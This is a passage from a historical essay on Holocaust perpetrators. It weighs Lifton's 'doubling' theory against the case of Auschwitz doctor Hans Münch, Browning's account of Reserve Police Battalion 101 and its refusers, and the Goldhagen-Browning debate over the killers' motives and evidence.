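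A good reply to much of this is that doubling may be more like grief than like a law of physics. Widows grieve in very different ways, and some hardly seem to grieve at all, but the idea of grief still has meaning. A clinician describes the general pattern and then its varieties, and the description is useful because it makes sense of people who would otherwise be baffling, such as Wirths, who furnished a nursery while he ran the selections.

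Lifton's description would not fit a doctor who forgot in Munich what he had done in Auschwitz, which would be closer to multiple personality. It also would not fit a doctor who spent a year calmly selecting prisoners for death while thinking of it as murder, one who became as callous to his own children as he was to the prisoners, or one who did not need to change when he arrived at the camp.

Mengele looks a lot like the last of these, and Lifton admitted as much before deciding that Mengele had doubled anyway. The problem is more with the claim that all the doctors doubled than with the idea of doubling itself. If Lifton had accepted Mengele as an exception, he would have had a narrower theory about men like Wirths, and other researchers could have looked for cases that did not fit it.

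### Ernst B. and Hans Münch

Much of what Lifton knew about how doctors adapted to Auschwitz came from Ernst B. Later writers have widely identified him as Hans Münch, a Bavarian bacteriologist, and the details match. Münch arrived in mid-1943, worked under Weber at the Hygienic Institute, was a friend of Mengele and was acquitted after the war.

Poland's highest court for Nazi crimes tried forty members of the Auschwitz staff in Kraków and acquitted only Münch. According to the translated verdict in Jewish Virtual Library's *The Nuremberg Trials*, the hearings ran from 24 November to 16 December 1947, and the court gave its judgment on 22 December. *Is Dr Munch a confused old man or a defiant Nazi?* (Karacs, 1998) reports that nineteen former prisoners had testified to his innocence. When the prosecutor asked Münch whether every other doctor could also have arranged not to take part in selections,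 he answered, "I think that was possible."

The prisoners gave specific accounts of Münch's kindness. Reyman, who worked at the Institute in Rajsko, a few kilometres from the main camp, testified that Münch forbade the punishment drills the SS called "sports activities", although Weber allowed them. In these drills, prisoners had to squat with poles in their outstretched hands until they collapsed. When the SS evacuated the camp in January 1945, Münch gave the prisoners at Rajsko food, medicines and three bottles of vodka. The Hungarian professor Geza Mansfeld, who worked for him there, said Münch had done good far beyond the ordinary laws of humanity. These men had seen how Münch behaved in his laboratories but had less chance to see what he did elsewhere in the camp.

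In September 1998, when Münch was 87, *Der Spiegel* published an interview in which he seemed to be a different man. *Was sonst nur mit Kaninchen möglich war* (Marsen, 1998) quotes much of it. Münch said he had been able to do experiments on people that were otherwise possible only on rabbits. He had infected prisoners with malaria and injected pus into the roots of their teeth. He described eastern European Jews as a terrible rabble. For the first time, he said he had performed selections, though only voluntarily and as a favour to people who would otherwise have had to live through another fortnight. "Of course I'm a perpetrator," he said, adding that he had saved many people by killing a few.

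His family and others who knew him said he was senile. His daughter told Karacs that he had no short-term memory. Paul Moor, who had made a documentary about him seventeen years earlier, talked to him again and concluded he was no longer of sound mind. The *Spiegel* reporter had watched *Schindler's List*, which runs more than three hours, with him just before the interview. German prosecutors opened a new investigation but dropped it in 2000 because of his dementia.

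The French case concerned a radio interview from the same year, in which Münch called sending Roma to the gas chambers "the only solution". His lawyer produced a certificate from a Munich psychiatrist describing "mental deterioration and memory problems". A court dismissed the case because of his age, but in May 2001 an appeals court found him guilty of supporting Nazi war crimes and inciting racial hatred. It imposed no sentence because he was senile, the news agency JTA reported. He died that December.

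Dementia cannot explain all of what he said, because Ernst B. had said similar things to Lifton some twenty years earlier. *A Human Being in an SS Uniform*, Lifton's chapter on him, records that he claimed to understand people who had advocated the Final Solution and said he "didn't really mind being there". Only one of the prisoner doctors Lifton talked to thought he was decent to individual Jews but hostile to Jews as a people. Extracts from the book on the website The Ethical Spectacle include his view that something had been "good with the Nazis". Willi Dreeßen, who headed the German office for investigating Nazi crimes, told Marsen that he had grown suspicious in 1985, when Münch kept telling a public meeting how well he had got on with Mengele. If the later interview shocked people, it was partly because they knew the legend of the good man of Auschwitz better than Lifton's chapter,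 which had already shown his ideology.

If Münch was telling the truth in 1998 about the selections and the harmful experiments, Lifton was wrong about the most important fact in the case and was explaining a refusal to perform selections that never happened. He attributed the refusal to Ernst B.'s ideal of integrity, perhaps taken from his father, and to a need for human contact that made Ernst B. less bound to absolute obedience than other doctors.

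The evidence does not settle the question. Imre Gönczy, another former prisoner, also said that Münch had taken part in selections, but prosecutors had investigated Münch in the 1960s and again in 1980 and dropped both cases for lack of evidence. We normally trust a confession because the speaker has something to lose by making it. That assumes he understands what he could lose, and by 1998 Münch may not have.

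Lifton was wary of Ernst B.'s account. Ernst B. was so pleasant at their first meeting that Lifton felt "a bit uneasy". He noticed that Ernst B. giggled when dreadful subjects came up and left verbs out of his sentences to avoid saying who had done what. He suspected that Ernst B. assumed he was Jewish and was keener to reach an accommodation with him as a result. In the third of their five interviews, Ernst B. warned that people reconstruct the past in their own favour, and made clear that he meant himself.

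But we can know that a witness shades his story without knowing where he does it. This man's statements vary even on how quickly people adapted to Auschwitz, on which Lifton's account of doubling partly depends. He told Lifton that a person could react normally only for the first few hours, but also that newcomers went on objecting for about fourteen days. In 1998 he said that it took two or three days to get used to the place. More than 250 German doctors experimented on people during the war, according to de Leeuw (2020), in *In the Name of Humanity*, while Lifton interviewed only three doctors who had worked in Auschwitz, so doubts about one of them matter a great deal.

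Lifton's own portrait of Ernst B. also suggests that he may have had only one self. Lifton thought the most persistent theme in Ernst B.'s life, from early childhood, was a search for acceptance and belonging. A man seeking acceptance might shake hands with prisoners, defend Mengele and charm an American psychiatrist for much the same reason. Lifton instead described him as having a prior self, an Auschwitz self and then a "postwar self".

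### Guilt, family life and the years after the war

If doubling is right, a doctor should feel little guilt about the killing, because his mind blocks it before he is aware of it. He may still feel guilty by the camp's standards, and guilt about the killing may surface in dreams. Ernst B. had a bad conscience about Delmotte, and he dreamed of running away to join the partisans with a young prisoner who drew pictures for the SS. If Waller is right, a doctor feels horror at first, but it fades as his beliefs change. If Bandura is right, he feels no guilt as long as his excuses convince him.

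Most perpetrators showed little guilt, which all three accounts can explain. Research by Christina Ullrich, summarised in Wette (2015), found that after the war they consistently lacked any sense of having done wrong. An article in The New York Review of Books describes Auschwitz doctors on trial who still held to an "Auschwitz code of values" and could not connect it with the charge that they had betrayed medicine. Wirths is a harder case for Waller. If his wife was right that selections kept causing him pain, playing the part had not brought his feelings into line with it. As his widow, though, she had obvious reasons to remember him this way.

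The doctors' life at home ought to be the best test. Lifton told Kreisler that they were ordinary fathers and husbands when they went home to Germany on leave. This poses the same problem for Waller's view as Stangl's devotion to his family. Waller could answer that the doctors changed their view of Jews and not their feelings for their children, but then he would expect the same home life as Lifton and Bandura do. Nobody observed these families systematically at the time, and most of what we know about them comes from the doctors and their relatives.

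The separation was not complete. Ernst B. had his wife and children drawn from a photograph by the prisoner who appeared in his dream, and he apparently sent the picture home. After the war he sometimes kept it in the bedroom and took it down when it gave him "too many bad dreams".

Münch's life after the war raises a problem that Waller does not seem to have considered. If acting a part changes what people believe, it should do so whether the part is good or bad. Münch spent nineteen months at Auschwitz and then about fifty years as a country doctor, a witness at Nazi trials and a speaker at commemorations. In 1995 he went back to Auschwitz with Eva Mozes Kor, who had survived Mengele's experiments on twins, and signed a declaration about what had happened there. If his remarks in 1998 showed what he really thought, half a century of playing the good man had not changed him very much. Lifton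 could say that the Auschwitz self had survived, but if Münch had died repentant, Lifton could just as easily have said that it had merged with the rest of him.

On this evidence, moral disengagement explains most of the doctors' behaviour with the fewest assumptions. It explains Wirths less well, because he seems to have found excuses and suffered anyway, and he remains the best case for doubling. But even he did not keep two separate selves, since he shared the camp's triumphs with his wife in his letters home.

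## How did the men of Reserve Police Battalion 101 become killers, and who refused?

The record of Reserve Police Battalion 101 is much fuller than the evidence on the Auschwitz doctors. Hamburg prosecutors questioned 210 of its former members between late 1962 and early 1967. In *Ordinary Men*, the historian Christopher Browning (1992) used the transcripts to follow the unit from its first massacre to its last. The battalion is also a good test of how people act when they have a choice, because its commander openly offered his men one.

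### Dockers, drivers and clerks

The battalion's roughly 500 men went to Poland in June 1942. Most of the rank and file came from the Hamburg area. Their average age was 39, which the army considered too old. About 63 percent were working class, with dockers and lorry drivers the largest groups, and about 35 percent were lower middle class, mainly salesmen and office workers. Nearly all had left school at fourteen or fifteen. They had grown up before Hitler came to power, in a city known as one of the least Nazi in Germany, so they had learned moral standards other than his.

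About a quarter of the rank and file belonged to the Nazi party. In his book, Browning calls this surprisingly high given the men's background, and suspects that the police may have favoured party members when they called up reservists. He is less careful in a later interview, Psychiatry Podcast's *Ordinary Men Transcript*, where he says the share was not remarkably different from the population's and calls the men a random selection.

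Major Wilhelm Trapp, the commander, was a 53-year-old career policeman whom the men called "Papa Trapp". He had joined the Nazi Party in December 1932, but the SS never admitted him. Two of his three company commanders, Wolfgang Hoffmann and Julius Wohlauf, were SS officers in their late twenties who thought him weak and unmilitary. The third, Hartwig Gnade, was a 48-year-old reservist. In November 1941 Gnade had escorted a trainload of Hamburg Jews to Minsk, where he and his men learned that another police battalion had been shooting Jews. He took his men out of the city on a night train so they would not get involved.

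Browning treats the testimony warily. The men were describing events more than twenty years old, and some lied to protect themselves. The prosecutors were looking for evidence of particular crimes and asked little about what anyone had thought. Only about 125 of the interrogations were detailed enough to help him reconstruct events. He had to promise not to identify the witnesses, so he used pseudonyms for everyone except Trapp and the company commanders.

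### Józefów, 13 July 1942

The men left their barracks in Biłgoraj at about two in the morning, and hardly any of them knew why. Around dawn they got out of their trucks outside Józefów, a village with about 1,800 Jewish inhabitants, and stood in a half-circle around Trapp. He was pale and had tears in his eyes. He said that the battalion had a frightfully unpleasant task, which he did not like, but that the orders came from the highest authorities. The battalion was to send the Jewish men of working age to a camp and shoot the women, children and old people. He said it might help them to remember that bombs were falling on women and children in Germany. Two witnesses recalled him saying that Jews in the village were involved with the partisans.

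Trapp then told them that any of the older men who did not feel up to it could step out. For some moments nobody moved. Then Otto-Julius Schimke stepped forward. His captain, Hoffmann, began to berate him, but Trapp cut Hoffmann off and took Schimke under his protection. Another ten or twelve men then came forward and handed in their rifles.

Trapp spent the day in the village and never went to the forest where his men were shooting. Several of them saw him weeping. He told one that such jobs did not suit him, "but orders are orders". His absence annoyed the men, one of whom remarked that they could not bear the sight either.

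The policemen searched the houses, shot those who were too old or sick to walk, and drove everyone else to the marketplace. Most seem to have let mothers carry their infants there, despite an order to shoot infants on the spot. The battalion doctor then drew the outline of a human body and showed the men of First Company where to place their bayonets to aim their shots. One man who remembered this lesson clearly also played the violin at the unit's social evenings, with the doctor accompanying him on the accordion.

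At the edge of the forest, each policeman of First Company paired off with one of the people from the truck, walked that person into the trees, made him or her lie face down, and fired into the neck. When this proved too slow, the officers sent in Second Company as well. Sergeant Heinrich Steinmetz again offered to excuse any man in his platoon who did not feel up to it. The men had already heard the first volleys and the cry from the marketplace, but nobody accepted.

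Many changed their minds once they had started. Walter Niehaus, a former cigarette salesman, shot an elderly woman and then told his sergeant that his nerves were finished. Georg Kageler, a tailor, completed one round of shooting. For the second he was given a mother and daughter, learned from talking to them that they were Germans from Kassel, and asked to stop. Franz Kastenbaum missed his fourth victim on purpose, ran into the woods, vomited and stayed there for two or three hours. More than twenty years later he went uninvited to the prosecutor's office because he had had no peace since denying that he remembered anything.

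Others found ways to continue. A metalworker from Bremerhaven said that he shot only children. The man next to him shot the mothers, and the metalworker told himself that a child could not live without its mother anyway.

By the time the shooting ended, at about nine in the evening, the men had killed some 1,500 people. Before the battalion left, a ten-year-old girl appeared, bleeding from the head. Trapp took her in his arms and told her that she would live. Back at the barracks the men ate little and drank heavily. That night one of them woke up firing his gun into the ceiling. Afterwards the men avoided talking about Józefów.

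Browning estimates that 10 to 20 percent of the men assigned to the firing squads either evaded the shooting or stopped partway. The figure is rough because it depends on statements by men who had good reason to tell a prosecutor that they had stopped early. It also includes some who had killed many people before stopping. One man admitted to shooting as many as twenty.

### From massacre to routine

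Nearly everyone was bitter about Józefów, even those who had shot all day, and one man told his first sergeant that he would go crazy if he had to do it again. On 17 August, Second Company helped kill 1,700 Jews at Łomazy. Auxiliaries whom the SS had recruited from Soviet prisoners of war and trained at a camp called Trawniki did most of the shooting. When they were too drunk to continue, the policemen took over for about two hours, in short turns. No officer offered to excuse them this time, and only two men later claimed to have avoided shooting. The policemen remembered Łomazy with much less horror than Józefów, although the killing there was at least as gruesome.

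After that the battalion mostly emptied ghettos and forced people onto trains to the gas chambers of Treblinka, shooting those who could not walk to the station. It deported more than 27,000 people in six weeks that autumn. The men could describe the summer's actions one by one and date them fairly well, but they had trouble telling the autumn's actions apart. Many spoke of the deportations as if they had barely taken part. According to Browning's earlier essay, *One Day in Jozefow*, their standard refrain was "I was only in the police cordon there."

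Jews who escaped the roundups hid in the forests, often in underground bunkers. Small patrols went after them, usually on a tip from a Polish informer, and shot everyone they found. The men called this the "Jew hunt", and two of them described it as their "daily bread". Once again they were killing people face to face, but many no longer seemed to mind. Adolf Bittner, who disapproved of the killing and said so, recalled that officers often had to turn volunteers away. Another man remembered his comrades joking about the shootings over lunch.

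Trapp changed too. In September 1942, after partisans killed one of his sergeants, he was ordered to execute 200 people in reprisal. He had 78 Poles shot in the village of Talcyn, choosing outsiders and the very poor so as not to anger the other villagers. To make up the number, he then sent his men into the ghetto of the nearby town of Kock, where they killed 180 Jews. The total was well above the 200 he had been ordered to kill, and nobody reported seeing him weep.

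Reserve Police Battalion 101 took part in the shooting of at least 38,000 Jews and the deportation of 45,000 to Treblinka. About 30,500 of those shot died at the Majdanek and Poniatowa camps on 3 and 4 November 1943, in an operation the SS called "Harvest Festival". The Security Police shot them while the battalion lined the route to the graves. The other 7,500 include the dead of Łomazy, most of whom the Trawniki men shot. The battalion's own men still killed several thousand people.

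Browning divides the men into three groups. A core of eager killers volunteered for firing squads and "Jew hunts". The largest group shot when assigned to but did not look for opportunities, and some of them held back when nobody was watching. The third group, those who refused or evaded shooting, made up less than 20 percent of the men. Browning gives no numbers for the first two groups, and he could hardly have got them from the interrogations, since few men would have told a prosecutor they had been eager.

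### Why most of them shot

In the last chapter of his book, Browning writes that in forty-five years of German trials, no defendant or lawyer had documented a case of a man being shot or sent to a concentration camp for refusing such an order. The threat of such punishment was nevertheless the usual excuse. The men might still have believed in the threat, but that is hard to accept, because their commander had protected Schimke in front of everyone.

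In the podcast interview, Browning says that the right to opt out remained a standing order throughout the battalion's time in Poland. His book shows that the right was less secure than that. At Józefów, two fathers begged Wohlauf to release them, and he told them they could lie down beside the victims. One lieutenant later tried to make all his men shoot. But a sergeant helped the two fathers get away at midday, and a man who walked off when he was told to shoot three women and a child had no trouble afterwards, which he believed was thanks to Trapp.

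Special selection explains even less. Himmler's staff carefully chose the officers of the mobile killing squads in Russia, but Browning thinks this battalion got the job because no other kind of unit was available. He also doubts that the battalion attracted violent men, since the police had drafted the reservists.

He gives careerism more weight, especially for the officers. In the autumn of 1942 Hoffmann had such severe stomach cramps that he directed his company from bed. He could have used the illness to get away from Poland, but he hid it from his superiors for as long as he could and bitterly fought Trapp's decision to remove him. Careerism seems a weaker explanation for the rank and file, since a docker in his forties had nothing obvious to gain by shooting people.

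The Order Police gave recruits a month of ideological education, and officers were supposed to lecture their men every week. Browning read the surviving material and found it dull and poorly aimed at middle-aged reservists. The most thorough pamphlet on race came out in 1943, when most of the battalion's victims in its own district were already dead. In September 1942, when the battalion had already carried out two massacres, an article for older reservists assured them that their work mattered, however trivial it seemed. Browning found no instruction in any of the material to kill unarmed women and children. He accepts that ten years of propaganda had affected the men, and quotes a lieutenant who admitted to "a certain aversion" to Jews.

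Browning rests most of his case on the remaining explanation, conformity. The battalion had to shoot whether or not a particular man did, so anyone who stepped out left his share of a horrible job to his comrades. He also implied that they were doing wrong. They were his only company in a hostile country, and most men found it easier to shoot than to risk being shunned. One man who quit after several rounds said that he had joined in because "no one wants to be thought a coward." Browning finds such admissions credible because wanting to fit in does not excuse a killer, whereas following orders seems to, as the psychologist Stanley Milgram had pointed out.

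The men's response to Trapp's offer at Józefów gives this explanation some support. Nobody stepped forward until Schimke did, which suggests that some of the men were waiting for someone else to go first. But the others came forward only after Trapp had silenced Hoffmann, so they may instead have been afraid of Hoffmann.

Conformity is a less convincing explanation for the "Jew hunts". A man could avoid most of these by standing at the back when an officer was choosing a patrol, and the officers had more volunteers than they needed. Browning argues that killing had brutalised the men by then, so that what began as conformity became a habit or even a pleasure. That is plausible, but hatred of Jews would explain the volunteers at least as well. The interrogations are poor evidence of whether the men felt such hatred, because the prosecutors rarely asked about it and a defendant would have been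 foolish to bring it up.

Tomasz Frydel's *Ordinary Men?* reviews the debate over the killers' motives, in which Daniel Goldhagen argued that antisemitism was the sole motive and most other historians have looked for a middle position. Edward Westermann studied Police Battalion 310 in Russia and argued that police culture turned the men into "ideological soldiers". Ian Rich found that in Battalions 304 and 314, young, strongly Nazi junior officers had far more influence than their numbers would suggest, while the rank and file were closer to ordinary citizens. Browning now thinks that a minority of ideologically motivated men formed a "crucial nucleus" in the police battalions.

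Rich's finding only partly fits Battalion 101. The officer who took most pleasure in the killing was Gnade, the elderly reservist, rather than either of the two young SS captains. Frydel studied the Polish police who served under German command and traced about seventy of them through post-war trials. He thinks their situation explains their behavior better than ideology does, and that the same policeman could be a collaborator in some respects and a hero in others.

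### Too weak to kill

Most of those who refused said they were too weak. Hans Dettelmann, a barber, told his lieutenant he had a "very weak nature", and the lieutenant let him go. Even in the 1960s, when a moral objection would have made them look better, the men who had stopped shooting mostly talked about physical revulsion.

On Browning's account, pleading weakness was the one way to refuse without accusing anybody. A man who said the killing was wrong would have implied that his comrades were murderers. By calling himself weak, he agreed that shooting a child took strength. The regime also tolerated weakness. In a speech to SS leaders in October 1943, Himmler demanded obedience but said that a man whose nerves were finished could be retired with a pension. Ernst B. relied on the same tolerance to get out of selections at Auschwitz.

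These men may still have had a moral objection. As Browning allows, revulsion at shooting a child may well be a moral response, even in someone who has no words for it. A few men objected on principle. One was a Communist, another had long been a Social Democrat, and a third, Bittner, once hit a comrade in the face for clubbing a Jewish woman. Bittner got extra Sunday duties, but no officer ever assigned him to a firing squad. Gustav Michaelson, who hung around the trucks at Józefów while his comrades jeered at him, also escaped the "Jew hunts". He said the officers wanted men for those, and in their eyes he was "no man".

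### Heinz Buchmann

The fullest case of refusal is a reserve lieutenant whom Browning calls Heinz Buchmann. He was 38, ran his family's lumber business in Hamburg and had belonged to the Nazi party since 1937. On the evening before Józefów, Trapp's adjutant told him what the battalion was going to do. Buchmann replied that as a Hamburg businessman and reserve lieutenant he would under no circumstances take part in an action in which "defenseless women and children are shot". The adjutant put him in charge of escorting the 300 or so men the battalion selected for labour. He took them to a camp in Lublin while his comrades shot their families.

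Afterwards Buchmann told Trapp that he would not take part in any action against Jews without a direct personal order, and he asked for a transfer home. Trapp, who had known Buchmann since 1939, when Buchmann was his driver, never gave him such an order and arranged to protect him. Headquarters sent the orders for these actions straight to Buchmann's deputy. When the deputy asked whether he wanted to come along, Buchmann knew to decline. He complained openly about the treatment of the Jews. Some of his men understood him and others looked down on him, but a few told their first sergeant that they would not take part any more either. The sergeant called them shitheads and mostly left them out of the actions.

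Buchmann complied at least once. In November 1942, when Trapp was away, the Security Police in Łuków ordered him to provide men for a mass shooting. He led them to the site, excused four who asked not to shoot, and walked some distance away while the rest went on. His transfer came through shortly afterwards, and he became adjutant to the police president of Hamburg. He left the police with a promotion.

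When prosecutors asked why he had behaved differently from the two captains, he said that they were young career policemen who wanted to become something, while he had a prosperous business to go back to. He also said that his work had given him a better overview of things and that he already knew many Jews. Browning suspects that he stressed the business partly to avoid condemning the captains, who were on trial. But Michaelson, a skilled craftsman with his own business, gave a similar reason. Having a livelihood outside the police evidently made it easier to refuse.

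His first answer to the adjutant is more interesting for the question of compartmentalization, because he named his roles as officer and businessman together and held that neither allowed him to shoot women and children.

### Back to Hamburg

Many of the men who survived the war went back to their old jobs. Hoffmann and Wohlauf continued their careers in the police, as did twelve of the 32 non-commissioned officers whose records Browning could trace. Twelve of the 174 ordinary reservists in his sample also stayed on as career policemen.

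Trapp and Buchmann were the first men to face a court, by accident. A policeman's estranged wife denounced him for his part in the Talcyn shooting, and he named his superiors. The British had arrested Trapp, and in October 1947 he, Buchmann, the first sergeant and the policeman were extradited to Poland. Their trial in Siedlce on 6 July 1948 lasted one day and dealt only with the 78 Poles. Jean-Charles Szurek's *The trial of Wilhelm Trapp* attributes this to an outlook shared by the British and Polish authorities after the war, in which the murder of the Jews did not count. Trapp and the policeman were executed that December, and Buchmann was sentenced to eight years.

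The Hamburg prosecutors eventually charged fourteen others. In April 1968 the court sentenced Hoffmann, Wohlauf and a lieutenant to eight years each and two sergeants to six and five. JTA's *Eleven Nazi Policemen Are Found Guilty of Wartime Mass Murder of Jews* reported at the time that the court found six more men guilty but did not punish them, on the grounds that they were subordinates who had merely carried out orders. This was an odd reason, since the case's own files showed how many subordinates had avoided shooting. On appeal, Hoffmann's sentence was reduced to four years and the sergeants escaped punishment. The only officer known to have refused had received a sentence as long as any the Hamburg court imposed. Even so, Browning regards the case as a rare success, because most investigations of police battalions never led to a charge.

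### Divided, or used to it?

There is little sign that these men had a second self. Browning told the podcast that one of the most shocking things he found was how quickly an event that had shattered them became routine. "They get used to killing people" explains the autumn of 1942 more simply than doubling does, and it also fits how their memories faded from vivid detail to a blur. James Waller's view that taking part in atrocity changes a person's only self suits Gnade particularly well. In 1941 he fled Minsk to avoid a massacre. By the following August he was making naked old men crawl in front of a grave while his sergeants beat them with clubs.

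The men did not keep home and work strictly apart either. Wohlauf took his new bride to watch the clearing of a ghetto. Lieutenant Paul Brand and his wife were having breakfast in a garden in Poland when a policeman came up and announced that he had not had his own breakfast yet, because he had not yet killed any Jews. Brand's wife called the man a scoundrel. Brand sent him away and then warned her that she would get into serious trouble if she talked like that.

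Thoughts of home gave some men a reason to stop. The two who pleaded with Wohlauf said they were fathers. So did a clerk at Łuków, who had three children and saw children among the people he was supposed to shoot. Unlike Stangl at Treblinka, the clerk connected these children with his own, and he asked Buchmann for another assignment.

Hoffmann looks like the best candidate for a divided man, since Browning describes his body as rebelling against what his mind had willed. But at the time Hoffmann blamed his cramps on a dysentery vaccine, and he attributed them to the shock of Józefów only in the 1960s, when that explanation suited him. Trapp was obviously in conflict at Józefów, but he seems to have applied his ordinary standards to the massacre, found it terrible, and ordered it anyway, which is closer to weakness of will than to compartmentalization.

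Getting used to killing explains why a man found the tenth shooting easier than the first, but not how he could go home to Hamburg and live as a waiter or a policeman for twenty years. Perhaps this needs no special explanation, because nobody in Hamburg was ordering him to kill. We cannot learn from the interrogations whether these men were gentle or brutal at home, since the prosecutors did not ask. The man who shot as many as twenty people at Józefów said that nobody had reflected on it at the time, and that it first occurred to him years later that it had not been right. If that is true, he had not yet considered in 1942 whether the killing was wrong, so he was not suppressing his conscience.

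## Did the killers believe they were doing right?

By January 1943 Captain Wolfgang Hoffmann of Reserve Police Battalion 101 had led his company in massacres and deportations. That month he refused, in writing, an order that his men sign a declaration not to steal, plunder or buy anything without paying. He called it "a piece of impertinence" to ask this of a decent German soldier. He wrote that his men behaved correctly of their own free will, not because they hoped for advantages or feared punishment. He said he regretted having to oppose the battalion commander, but the demand had injured his sense of honour and he would not sign.

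The political scientist Daniel Goldhagen begins *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996) with this letter because it contradicts the view that the killers could not disobey. An officer who defied his commander over a form about petty theft could also have defied him over a massacre. Hoffmann plainly had moral standards, and in Goldhagen's view the killing did not offend them. If that is right, he had a single morality that did not extend to Jews, and we need neither a second self nor excuses to explain how he could be decent at home.

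The letter is good evidence that Hoffmann felt free to disobey, but poorer evidence of what he thought about the killing, which he does not mention in the passages Goldhagen quotes. An ambitious officer writing to his superiors would have praised his men's convictions whatever he privately believed. Hoffmann was hurt that someone might take him for a thief, but showed no particular concern for the people his men might have robbed. Stangl showed the same kind of correctness over the stolen watch at Treblinka.

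### Goldhagen's argument

Goldhagen argued that the killers had consulted their own convictions, judged the extermination of the Jews to be right, and "did not want to say 'no.'" He thought earlier writers had all been wrong to ask how people could be brought to do something they did not believe in. Those writers had answered with coercion, obedience, pressure from comrades, careerism, or the division of the work into tasks so small that nobody felt responsible.

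Goldhagen called the conviction behind this "eliminationist" antisemitism, the belief that the Jews were a separate race, evil by nature and very powerful, and that Germany would not be safe until it was rid of them and their influence. He set out its history in a debate with Browning in Washington in April 1996, published as *The “Willing Executioners”/“Ordinary Men” Debate* (Goldhagen, Browning and Wieseltier, 1996). He said that of 28 prominent antisemitic writers who proposed solutions to the "Jewish Problem" between 1861 and 1895, 19 called for physical extermination. He argued that such antisemitism was the common sense of German society by the time Hitler came to power, and that it could lead to discrimination, expulsion or murder, depending on what the state chose to organise.

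Battalion 101 was important to this argument because its men were unremarkable. Goldhagen counted 550 men who served in it during the killing in Poland. About a third of them, across all ranks, belonged to the Nazi party, and only 21 belonged to the SS. He treated the men as a fair sample of Germans and concluded that most other Germans would also have killed if the state had posted them to such a unit.

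Goldhagen also insisted that a historian has to explain more than the killing. Someone who kills reluctantly does as little as he can, so Goldhagen looked for what the men did beyond their orders. A sergeant named Bekemeier made a group of Jews crawl through a water hole while singing, then shot an old man in the mouth because he could not walk any further. A policeman named Koch boasted when his comrades laughed at the pieces of a boy's brain stuck to another man's sidearm. The men hung photographs of their actions on a wall and ordered copies, and one of them bought pictures that included events he had not attended. On the "Jew hunts", small patrols searched the countryside with hardly any supervision. They could easily have failed to find anyone, but they found and shot a great many people.

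Goldhagen's most impressive evidence comes from the guards of the Helmbrechts camp, who marched about 580 Jewish women and 600 other women prisoners away from it in the last month of the war. On the second day, one of Himmler's adjutants ordered the guards to stop killing and to treat the prisoners well. Over the next three weeks, according to Goldhagen, they killed 275 of the Jewish women and none of the others. Obedience cannot explain this, and the other prisoners allow a comparison that is rarely possible with Battalion 101. But the guards had learned in the camp to treat Jews worse than other prisoners, so we cannot tell how many had brought their hatred from home.

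### Which testimony to trust

Browning and Goldhagen agreed that very large numbers of ordinary Germans took part and that many did so voluntarily. They disagreed about why, partly because they believed different parts of the same Hamburg interrogations.

Goldhagen excluded anything a perpetrator said in his own favour unless other evidence supported it. Browning reported in the debate that Goldhagen compared relying on such uncorroborated statements to writing a history of American crime from what criminals tell the police. The case for this rule is obvious, since the men were talking to prosecutors and many of them lied.

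Claims of reluctance are nearly always self-serving, so a historian who discards the uncorroborated claims of horror and keeps the admissions of zeal will find zealous killers whatever the men were really like. Browning called this "methodological determinism". His example was Franz Kastenbaum, who returned to the investigators uninvited two days after his denial and described shooting people at Józefów, then missing on purpose and vomiting. Read strictly, Goldhagen's rule would accept his account of the first three victims and reject his account of the vomiting, although the same honesty led Kastenbaum to report both.

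Goldhagen also noted that the policemen did not claim to have deliberately overlooked hidden Jews, and he took this omission as a sign of their zeal. But the rule would have excluded any such claim that lacked corroboration.

Browning's own method also has a weakness. He was prepared to believe testimony that was unusually detailed and vivid and had a "feel" of plausibility, but a practised liar can produce such testimony. Kastenbaum is convincing less because his story is vivid than because he had successfully kept silent and then chose to speak.

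Witnesses with no reason to protect the police are a better check on both historians. Browning found one in Oswald Rufeisen, a Jew who passed as a Pole and worked for eight months as an interpreter at a German police post in Mir, in Belorussia. Like the men of Hamburg's battalion, the Germans there were middle-aged reservists who killed Jews in ghettos and hunted down those who escaped. Rufeisen told the historian Nechama Tec that three of the thirteen Germans consistently stayed away from these expeditions and nobody bothered them. He called the second in command "a beast in the form of a man". He thought the rest saw fighting partisans as a proper military job and killing Jews as something "dirty", which was better not discussed.

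This testimony is hard to reconcile with the idea that the whole unit believed it was doing something noble. It also makes Browning's estimate that 10 to 20 percent of Battalion 101's shooters refused or dropped out look reasonable, though thirteen men are a very small sample. It doesn't show that the other ten had a bad conscience, since people can think a job is dirty and still believe someone has to do it.

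### The Luxembourgers

If a peculiarly German hatred explains the killing, men from elsewhere in the same unit should have behaved differently. Fourteen men from Luxembourg, which Germany had annexed, went to Poland with Battalion 101 in June 1942. They were aged 20 to 24 and had volunteered for Luxembourg's small army before the war. Goldhagen mentions them in a sentence on the battalion's make-up, while Browning saw them as something close to a controlled experiment.

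Almost nobody described what the Luxembourgers did. One German witness remembered that they belonged to Lieutenant Buchmann's platoon and missed the shooting at Józefów because they spent the day guarding the Jews selected for labour. After that, he said, the company captain tended to leave older men behind, but the Luxembourgers "were in fact present at every action". Two of them, Jean Heinen and Roger Wietor, published short memoirs in 1986, neither of which mentioned Jews. Wietor said that he had passed information and captured weapons to the Polish resistance, and Heinen said that Luxembourgers had pretended their machine guns were jammed.

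Browning argued from this silence. Both men listed every act of defiance they could think of, so they would surely have mentioned refusing to shoot Jews. German witnesses could still name the battalion's refusers twenty years later, and none of them named a Luxembourger. The inference is sensible, but this is a weak experiment because it depends on a single witness, who said only that the men were present. They may also have been antisemites, since antisemitism was not confined to Germany.

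Goldhagen made that last point himself about helpers from other countries, saying that antisemitism was widespread in Europe but only Germany had a government prepared to act on it. This is plausible, but it weakens his theory. If Ukrainian auxiliaries and Croatian fascists could kill Jews just as cruelly, a hundred years of specifically German culture may not have been necessary. In his book he recommended studying the non-German killers through both their beliefs and their situation, and Browning asked why he did not study the Germans the same way.

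Trapp's men also killed Poles. Goldhagen wrote that Trapp wept again in September 1942, when his men shot Poles at Talcyn, while they were killing Jews throughout the region without such reluctance. Browning answered that Trapp had wept over the Jews of Józefów too, and that the men later became casual about killing Poles. In January 1943 some of them were about to go to the cinema when they heard that Poles had shot a German policeman. They drove to the village of Niezdów, where only the oldest inhabitants had stayed. During the reprisal they learned that the policeman was only wounded, but they still killed twelve to fifteen old people, mostly women, burned the village down and went back to the cinema.

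Niezdów shows that the men could kill harmless old women without believing that these women were part of a worldwide Jewish conspiracy. It does not show that the men felt the same about Poles and Jews. They never tried to kill every Pole in the district, because nobody had told them to.

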